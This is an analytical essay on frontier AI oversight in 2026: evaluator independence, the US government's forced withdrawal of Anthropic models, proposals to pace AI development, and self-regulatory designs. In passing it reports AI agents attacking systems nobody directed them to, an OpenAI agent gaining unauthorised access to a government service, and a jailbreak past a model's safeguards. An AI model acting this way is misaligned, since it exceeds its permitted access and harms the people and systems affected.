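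Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asks staff who investigate grants to declare conflicts of interest. Its lawyers can then recommend telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator. GovAI's researchers can cite their published criticism of Anthropic as evidence of their independence.

These policies deal with individuals, but Bak-Coleman objects to the whole structure. A grant investigator with no personal conflict may still work for a funder whose donors have stakes in AI companies. He anticipates the reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold their shares. He answers that the public would not accept similar links between oil companies, a charity they had inspired and the people who check for pollution.

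Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the independence standard that the Forum issued in December 2025. He argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore assess a company while considering an offer from it. He also argues that no disclosure rule can remove an evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. A waiting period like the one Anderljung and colleagues proposed for officials in 2023 would easily close the gap in the employment check. The fear will remain as long as companies can choose whether to give evaluators access.

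### What ties can and cannot prove

Ties to a company can give someone a reason to judge it leniently. They can also justify doubting a verdict when its evidence is secret, as much of METR's November evidence is. But they cannot show that the verdict is wrong, or that an evaluator without ties would have reached a different one.

An evaluator's record is better evidence of whether it is independent, and criticism is stronger evidence than approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent evaluator would find serious fault with 40% of company reports and a compliant one with 10%. A reader who starts at a 50% chance that the evaluator is independent should raise it to 80% after one serious criticism, but lower it only to 40% after one clean verdict. Criticism is weaker evidence if compliant evaluators sometimes find fault to look credible. If they found serious fault with 30% of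 reports, one criticism would raise the chance only to 57%.

METR has such a record. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR published its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Together with the November review, this is good evidence that METR does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. It is weaker evidence about what METR would do if a critical finding threatened a major launch, because in both cases Anthropic could accept the criticism without giving up a release.

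A direct test would give two teams, one with close industry ties and one without, the same access to the same model. The Forum's letter asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make something like this possible, but only if some of the evaluators studied the same question.

Evaluators' reliance on frontier companies is easier to fix for money than for access. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments, so that no evaluator would depend financially on the company it was examining. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members. The companies could still decide which evaluators to admit unless a law took away that choice. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California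 and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. With a legal right of access, evaluators would no longer need to stay on good terms with the companies, though the same small group of people would probably do the work at first.

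## Government intervention and calls for a ban, 2026

Defenders of lab-friendly policy say that stronger policy has no real chance of adoption. Two events in American politics in 2026 do not fit this claim well. In June the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. In September the heads of several labs called for AI development to slow down, and President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried.

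### From a voluntary framework to a forced withdrawal

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The White House responded by drafting an executive order. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

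The signed text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
2. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
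3. Developers and the government choose those partners together.

The order also states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, it accommodates the labs, since a company can decline to take part without breaking any rule. An article in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further unless a new or existing law authorized it, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

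Ten days later the Commerce Department used existing export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer on 12 June, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). The department had reportedly acted after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Anthropic had its models back online on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

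The legal basis was weak. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the action unprecedented because it treated the mere use of a model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considered whether Commerce could have put the models themselves on its list of controlled goods. But the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

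The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI released it to a small group of partners instead of the public. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure. The administration cleared a general release on about 8 July.

### A licence without published rules

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. He writes that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public can use it. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but the company had just watched the government shut off a competitor's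 models.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a bar would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on access to the models. The legal group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release any.

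People who seldom agree with Conner reached similar conclusions. An author at the Foundation for American Innovation had called the order an involuntary approval system when Trump signed it, and wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the events of June proved it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

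Conner is right about the effect, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is, because a company applying for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal a refusal. His evidence also comes mostly from two cases within a month of each other. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the government has controlled later releases.

The June action was still a constraint, which disproves the claim that governments adopt only what labs accept. Defenders of that claim can still argue that it holds for legislation, since Congress had no part in the action and the withdrawal lasted 19 days.

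The government's motive is disputed. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February, and the administration was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that a grudge against Anthropic was not the only motive, because OpenAI had no such dispute with the government. Conner himself concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way.

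The episode also changed what companies said they wanted. By late June some people in the industry would have welcomed a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The rules a lab will accept depend on what it expects to get otherwise. A researcher who treats the rules companies say they could accept as a fixed limit will therefore propose rules that are too weak whenever the companies' alternative is about to get worse.

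### What governance research contributed

Governance research played little visible part in the withdrawal. The known causes are Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, Amazon's report and perhaps the feud. The order also gave the main technical decision to an intelligence agency that used secret tests, not to the evaluators and institutes that had worked on the problem since 2023.

Some of the order's ideas resemble those of governance researchers, such as a capability threshold and government access before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order laid the groundwork for a mandatory system by creating a benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous. This fits the hope that modest policy makes stricter policy easier later. But officials worried about hacking might well have thought of testing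 models for it without reading any governance research.

The influence of governance research is easier to trace in what Anthropic asked for. In June its chief executive proposed that the government authorise private organisations to evaluate models. He called this a "regulatory markets" approach, the name Clark and Hadfield had given their plan in 2020, and thanked Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, for comments on a draft. So researchers helped shape a lab's request, in this case for much stricter rules than the lab had supported before.

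### What the labs asked for

Two days before the export controls, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for something like the Federal Aviation Administration for AI, with the power to keep an unsafe product off the market. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that these were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". He thought Mythos had changed this by making the risks undeniable.

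Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, with the essay. Its main elements were:

- A qualified third party must test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government can block or deter the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks in these areas, with protections against political favouritism.
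- Companies must protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

During the fight over SB 1047, Amodei expected stricter rules to make sense in two or three years, and he asked for them in just under two. This is the best evidence so far that a lab's support for weak rules can turn into support for strong ones. But it only shows what Anthropic requested, because Congress did not act on the proposal. The framework would also still have let companies train dangerous models and use them internally.

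The labs' employees went further in July. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help "buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. Two nonprofits, Encode and the evaluator Guidelight, supported the statement.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He argued this because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian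 governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean "halting model training". He thought the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

His second essay, on 30 November, asked for legislation covering both training and release. The government could block either, and a significantly more capable new model could not be used to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions that critics of weak federal law should welcome: states should be free to go further in most areas, and compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

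The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these steps would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, which he stresses are very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
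| Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if it continued | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Because research continues during Anthropic's six-week training delay, he puts the delay's effect at just two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would require a deal with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a mathematician and longtime critic of the race, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models remain before the critical point, in which case six such waits would total 12 weeks.

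By these estimates, even the strictest proposal from a lab's chief executive would slow AI down by months. It would still be a constraint in the sense used here, because an agency could lengthen the wait or block a model outright.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills propose very different remedies. The Center for American Progress describes the AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to let a government restrict a model under proper legal controls. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw a whole class of systems.

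| Policy | What it would forbid | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Nothing; developers volunteer their models | In force, with its framework unpublished |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Releasing a model that the government finds too dangerous in one of four areas | A company's proposal |
| Amodei's November principles | Also training or internally using such a model, and using a new one to improve the next too soon | An outline |
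| AI Kill Switch Act | No class of AI in advance; it concerns intervention against dangerous models | Introduced, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI, systems with listed "precursor" traits, and advanced development during a pause | Introduced, not law |

Anthropic's proposals would let a lab that passed its tests keep scaling, but the Sanders and Casar bill would require it to stop. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach existing systems. The article also reports that Casar now describes a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention. Casar and Amodei are therefore much closer on this subject than on a general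 pause, and it is the most likely subject for a law that both a lab and its critics could support.

Polls suggest that voters would accept much stricter AI regulation than Congress has passed. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

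The 63% may include people who mainly dislike data centres, and few respondents will have weighed the possible downsides of a pause. Still, given these numbers, it is hard to blame the lack of legislation on public indifference. The claim by Karnofsky and other defenders that political will is weak can now apply only to officials.

### Asking permission to slow down

Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs their chips, disagreed. The administration called the idea a hoax, and Trump made his threat. The policy failed even though the leading labs said they could accept it. Researchers assessing what is feasible therefore have to consider the chip industry and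 the White House as well as the labs.

The government adopted a much softer measure. At the end of September the heads of the labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement described in its text as "morally binding". The accord approves regular meetings at which companies set safety standards, and some of the companies are now building an industry-run standards body. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended it, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Austin interprets the accord and the investigation together as permission for coordination the administration likes and a threat against any coordination that slows AI down.

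On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

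The Accord does not protect the labs from lawsuits, because a president's approval does not repeal a statute that lets private parties sue. A law requiring every lab to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. The labs therefore have an honest reason to ask for legislation, and critics have a reason to doubt that voluntary coordination can replace it.

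### Too dangerous to trust, or too eager to warn

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose sister organisation had backed SB 1047, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker.

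The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably didn't agree on a remedy. But the statement counts against the view that closeness to the labs has silenced the field, because a prominent safety organisation attacked Anthropic, the lab with the strongest ties to the field, while it was selling shares.

Six weeks earlier, Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, had published advice to individuals, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The next day, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, which weakened the case for staying.

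Amodei gives the fullest answer to both in his second essay, where he argues that a careful company at the front leads the others to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those firms then take more interest in it. If safety-minded people refused to work at any frontier lab, this pressure would disappear. The July statement also carried weight because its signers still worked at the companies. Mowshowitz replies that a lab which races to superintelligence to lead on safety makes its rivals race on both, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Neither side can show what the other labs would have done without Anthropic. If people followed Bengio's advice, the public would also lose some of its informants, though people who resign can often say more.

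The opposite accusation is that the warnings are a trick, a form of regulatory capture in Stigler's sense. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's proposals would bring fresh claims that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. In September, the blogger Trent wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

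Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives three reasons to reject it:

- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Several people have also given up large amounts of company stock in order to issue warnings.
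- The companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and spoke publicly in 2017 about preventing an arms race between labs.
- As a corporate plot, it would be very stupid.

The first two points are strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, though Alexander's example of Geoffrey Hinton is weaker than he makes it sound, because Hinton worked at Google until he quit to speak out. The year's events support the third point, since talk of danger brought Anthropic a forced withdrawal, a presidential threat, a federal investigation and a lawsuit. Its shares did rise about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, but one morning's trading is poor evidence that the warnings were a plan to raise the share price.

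However, Alexander's argument addresses only whether Anthropic is sincere. A sincere company can still propose rules that suit it, and Anthropic could afford expensive mandatory testing more easily than a small rival could. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that the leader of the company winning the race should not decide how fast it goes.

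## Whether AI oversight meets the conditions of responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory provides the strongest defence of working closely with the labs. In 2023 nobody knew which precautions would keep a frontier model safe, and the people best placed to find out worked for the labs. A regulator that began with detailed rules and large fines would probably have got the rules wrong and led the labs to tell it as little as possible. On this view, governments should let companies write their own rules, learn which ones work, and get tougher with any company that abuses the arrangement.

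Some of what followed fits this account. Anthropic discovered that thresholds set years in advance worked badly, and it did so before any legislature had copied them. California made publishing frameworks compulsory, and Illinois later required outside evaluation.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case for applying responsive regulation to AI. Four of its five authors worked at GovAI. It recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and replace them with more specific rules over time. Meanwhile, regulators and outside parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their own expertise. The paper frames this as a choice between principles and rules, so reading it as responsive regulation requires some inference. *Regulatory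 Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) mentions enforced self-regulation, but presents its own plan as going further.

AI policy also departs from the theory in two ways. First, a regulator using the enforcement pyramid escalates when a firm behaves badly, whereas scaling policies raise requirements as models become more capable. That is sensible, but it does nothing about a company that breaks its commitments. Second, AI governance researchers have mostly hoped to add severe penalties later, but the theory calls for holding them in reserve from the start.

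### Will the next round matter?

Labs and their overseers deal with each other often. New models appear every few months, Anthropic issues regular risk reports, and METR has staff inside the company. But how much a lab cares about future dealings matters more than how frequent they are.

In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a firm gains nothing by cheating once and then making amends if it gives the next round at least two thirds of the weight of the present one. If a lab sees a 40% chance that the next round will not matter, because it will have won the race or the harm will be irreversible, it gives that round a weight of only 0.6 even if it is perfectly patient. It then gains 2 now by cheating and loses 1.8 later (3 × 0.6), so cooperation fails.

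| Situation | Gain from cheating once | Expected cost later | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next round is certain to matter | 2 | 3 | No |
| 40% chance that it will not matter | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| The same 40%, but a punished round is worth −1 instead of 0 | 2 | 2.4 | No |
| The same 40% and heavier penalty, but only half of breaches come to light | 2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| The same 40% and the original penalty, but cheating pays 6 instead of 5 | 3 | 1.8 | Yes |

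The 40% is invented, and at 30% the lab would cooperate. At a weight of 0.6, the lab would still lose by cheating for ever, because it would give up 3 in total to gain 2. It is instead tempted to follow the rules most of the time, break them for one important release, and apologise afterwards. An overseer with a good record of cooperation might therefore be least prepared for the most important breach.

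The same threshold applies to the overseer. If it also sees a 40% chance that there will be no useful next round, it does better by being strict now. This quantifies Baldwin and Black's objection that a regulator facing catastrophe may have to start near the top of the pyramid.

A heavier penalty can restore cooperation, but only if the overseer catches most breaches. Requiring approval before release stops the lab from collecting the reward at all. This can work however little the lab values the future, provided the overseer can recognise a dangerous model.

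### Who finds out, and who can act on it

Outsiders can see much more than they could in 2023, as METR's reviews of Anthropic in November showed. But such access still depends on the company's invitation, and California's SB 53 does not require independent compliance checks.

At OpenAI, some of the most damaging information came out through the press. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its own staff's cybersecurity concerns months before the Hugging Face hack. The newspaper had seen company emails, but these became public only after the damage was done, and a regulator cannot plan inspections around leaks.

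One remedy would be a register of frontier models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but not AI models. Under a plan she and two colleagues first proposed in July 2023, a developer would tell the government, in confidence, how it had trained a model, which tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test to be registered. Registration would let officials see the whole industry, which an evaluator working inside one or two labs cannot do.

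Tripartism would also give a public-interest group a place in negotiations and the right to go to court. In AI, different organisations hold different parts of this role. METR has inside information but no enforcement power. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped to bring a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, but it had to rely on a Californian computer-fraud law because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. No group has both METR's inside information and the nonprofit's legal rights, a combination that would come close to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

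### A very small fine and a very large switch

The bottom of the American pyramid has many measures, including company frameworks, critical reports from evaluators, and the commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September. The commitments cover independent audits and internal controls, but Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing them. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

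The next level up is SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation. The top level is the government's power to make a lab withdraw its models, which it used against Anthropic in June under export controls. American law provides very few intermediate powers, such as ordering further tests or suspending one model for a fixed period under published criteria. The government is therefore in the position of Ayres and Braithwaite's television regulator, whose only threat is too large to use over a late report or a missing test.

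The June action was also a poor deterrent because it did not respond to a broken promise, and deterrence needs a link between conduct and punishment. Other labs learned that the government could switch off a model, but not how to avoid this, and the government's framework for releases is still secret.

Registration could provide a more orderly version of the same power. Hadfield proposes requiring commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a worker has permission to work. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. She leaves some design questions open, including whether businesses must check models they download and run internally. Suspending registration would also do little about a model that is dangerous inside the lab before anyone buys it.

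Other governments may supply some of the missing steps. On 10 November Australia announced a new AI regulator, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government Medicare statistics service in June. According to Lexie White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the planned duties include risk assessments, incident reports and third-party testing. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Losing access to a market is a believable threat, but the standards are not yet law, and a lab might leave Australia rather than lose its lead.

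### Harm that nobody can undo

A lab can correct some failures quickly. It can always switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with two models in June. But it cannot recall stolen weights or undo an attack that a model has already helped carry out.

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student who proposes an industry regulator for AI, argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that courts also act too late in such cases. A lab that causes a catastrophe will be unable to pay for the damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

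A regulator can still reasonably start with persuasion, such as a letter, when a lab publishes a report late or documents a test badly, because there will be time to escalate. It should not do the same when someone steals a dangerous model's weights or a lab releases a model that could help build a biological weapon. Cooperative oversight of AI therefore makes most sense for routine compliance and least sense for the catastrophic risks that motivated frontier regulation.

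### Principles that harden into rules

The plan proposed by Schuett and colleagues is open to an obvious form of capture, because a broad principle lets companies decide what it means and an inexperienced regulator will tend to accept their interpretation.

Schuett and colleagues anticipate much of this. They want close oversight from the beginning because they assume that the labs' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They also assume that it is easier for a regulator to judge whether a company's practices are good enough than to write detailed rules. This second assumption is plausible, and it answers the claim that governments must either leave the labs alone or specify every test.

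However, American legislators have hardly tried the plan. SB 53 makes companies publish their approach to safety, but nobody with legal authority decides whether the approach is adequate. The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047 was much closer to an enforceable principle. SB 53's weaknesses are therefore little evidence of how the plan would work, and the plan's supporters cannot count the law as a success.

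The change from principles to rules is the other weak point. If a law sets no date or trigger for that change, companies comfortable with a vague duty can lobby to keep it. Christine Parker's study of the Australian competition regulator showed how effective such pressure can be even when a regulator has an established enforcement pyramid.

Anthropic's policy requests have escalated in a similar way, from transparency rules in 2025 to government power over releases, and then over training, in 2026. Critics can object that the company chooses when to ask for the next step, and may wait until strict rules would hurt its rivals more than itself. In its defence, the later proposals would give the decision to the government, though Congress has adopted none of them. These steps also respond to what models can do, so such a system would still need separate penalties for companies that break the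 rules.

### Private regulators

Hadfield and Clark revised their plan for a market in regulators partly to address the objection that industry experts would end up making political choices. They say governments lack the technical skill to turn their aims into workable requirements, while industry standard-setters lack the democratic authority to decide, for instance, how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. Governments would therefore choose the outcomes, and licensed private regulators would work out how to achieve them.

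The plan's main attraction is better detection, because competing regulators would have a reason to invent tools that governments are unlikely to build. A private regulator of banks, for example, could use machine learning to sample a bank's transactions and audit its AI systems automatically.

One objection is that companies could capture private regulators, since they would pay their own regulators and could switch to more lenient ones, as happened with credit ratings. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would license the regulators and audit them against the outcome it had chosen. Thomas replies that officials would then have to develop and run their own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work.

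Thomas has the stronger argument for frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark now allow the required outcome to be a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents, instead of a number. A principle can cover risks nobody can measure, but it also makes it harder for the public auditor to tell a lenient regulator from a strict one, which was supposed to be the auditor's job. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers, so legislators would have good reason to examine who approves the regulators and who can dismiss them.

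Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed a voluntary version. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it would work like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and can show that they are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may ask one of them to certify that it meets the body's safety and security standards. The body audits it once a year.
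3. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the standards, and the commission can withdraw the licence of a body that ignores breaches.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He thinks judges and juries without special expertise would do a poor job of writing the first AI safety standards. He also expects competition between private bodies to keep rules from growing steadily more complicated and expensive.

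His plan has more intermediate penalties than current American law, because a lab could lose its legal protection without having to shut down. But the harshest penalty only returns a lab to the legal position it would have had without certification, and a lab that expects to win the race may not care much about that. The incentive to stay certified also shrinks if companies persuade legislators to limit lawsuits in some other way, even if the scheme itself doesn't change.

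Developers might also shop around for a lenient certifier. Ball's main reply is that the commission can revoke that certifier's licence. Thomas explains that every developer the body certified would then lose its protection, so each has a reason to want the others held to a strict standard. He adds that this pressure disappears if a body has few members. Ball wants some bodies to serve small niches, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. A commission might also hesitate to expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once, which is the television station problem again.

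### An industry regulator under public supervision

Thomas would make membership compulsory. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A brokerage cannot trade securities without belonging to it. The industry funds FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, and FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently ban a member. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts.

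For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join the Frontier Model Forum, which already includes every major lab except xAI. The Forum would write the rules, and the agency could change or reject them. Small updates, such as a new testing benchmark, would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A developer that skipped them could be fined and have its model suspended, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

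This design meets the most conditions of the ones considered here. It has middle steps as well as a ban at the top, and it applies before release. It also addresses the competitive pressure that Anthropic blamed for the end of its pause commitment, at least among companies subject to American law.

Capture is the main objection here too. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part but cannot replace public oversight. He wants to avoid a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

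Others object to the antitrust protection such a body would need. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies want a regulator of their own, an end to state rules and immunity from laws against collusion, all of which would free them from existing law.

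Thomas first replies that every system faces capture, including the present one, in which companies lobby in private. That is true but doesn't show that his system would face less capture. His other arguments are better. He argues that officials could watch about a dozen AI companies much more closely than the SEC can watch more than 3,000 brokers, and that compliance costs would hardly keep out new competitors, because training a frontier model already costs billions. He also points out that past scandals led to reforms, such as board seats for the public after a price-fixing affair in 1994 and an office for whistleblowers after Bernie Madoff's fraud.

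However, dealing repeatedly with a small number of companies makes capture easier as well as cooperation. Thomas acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power. He would give each member a seat on the board and add independent directors. With 12 members, an independent majority like the one FINRA must have would require at least 13 outsiders who understand frontier AI and have no financial tie to a lab. They would be hard to find because many experts have worked for the companies or their funders.

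### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The labs are now building a body that resembles FINRA but lacks its legal basis. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

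| Design | Who writes the detailed standards? | Must labs take part? | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles first, from Schuett and colleagues | Companies at first, with more government rules later | Yes | Depends on the law |
| Regulatory markets, from Hadfield and Clark | Licensed private regulators | Yes | Penalties set by the private regulator |
| Private governance, from Ball | Licensed private bodies | No | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
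| Supervised industry body, from Thomas | The industry body, subject to a public agency | Yes | A ban on operating |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The labs' own organisation | No law requires it | Not announced |

The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can end a broker's career because federal law makes membership a condition of doing business, but a lab expelled from the Authority could go on selling its models.

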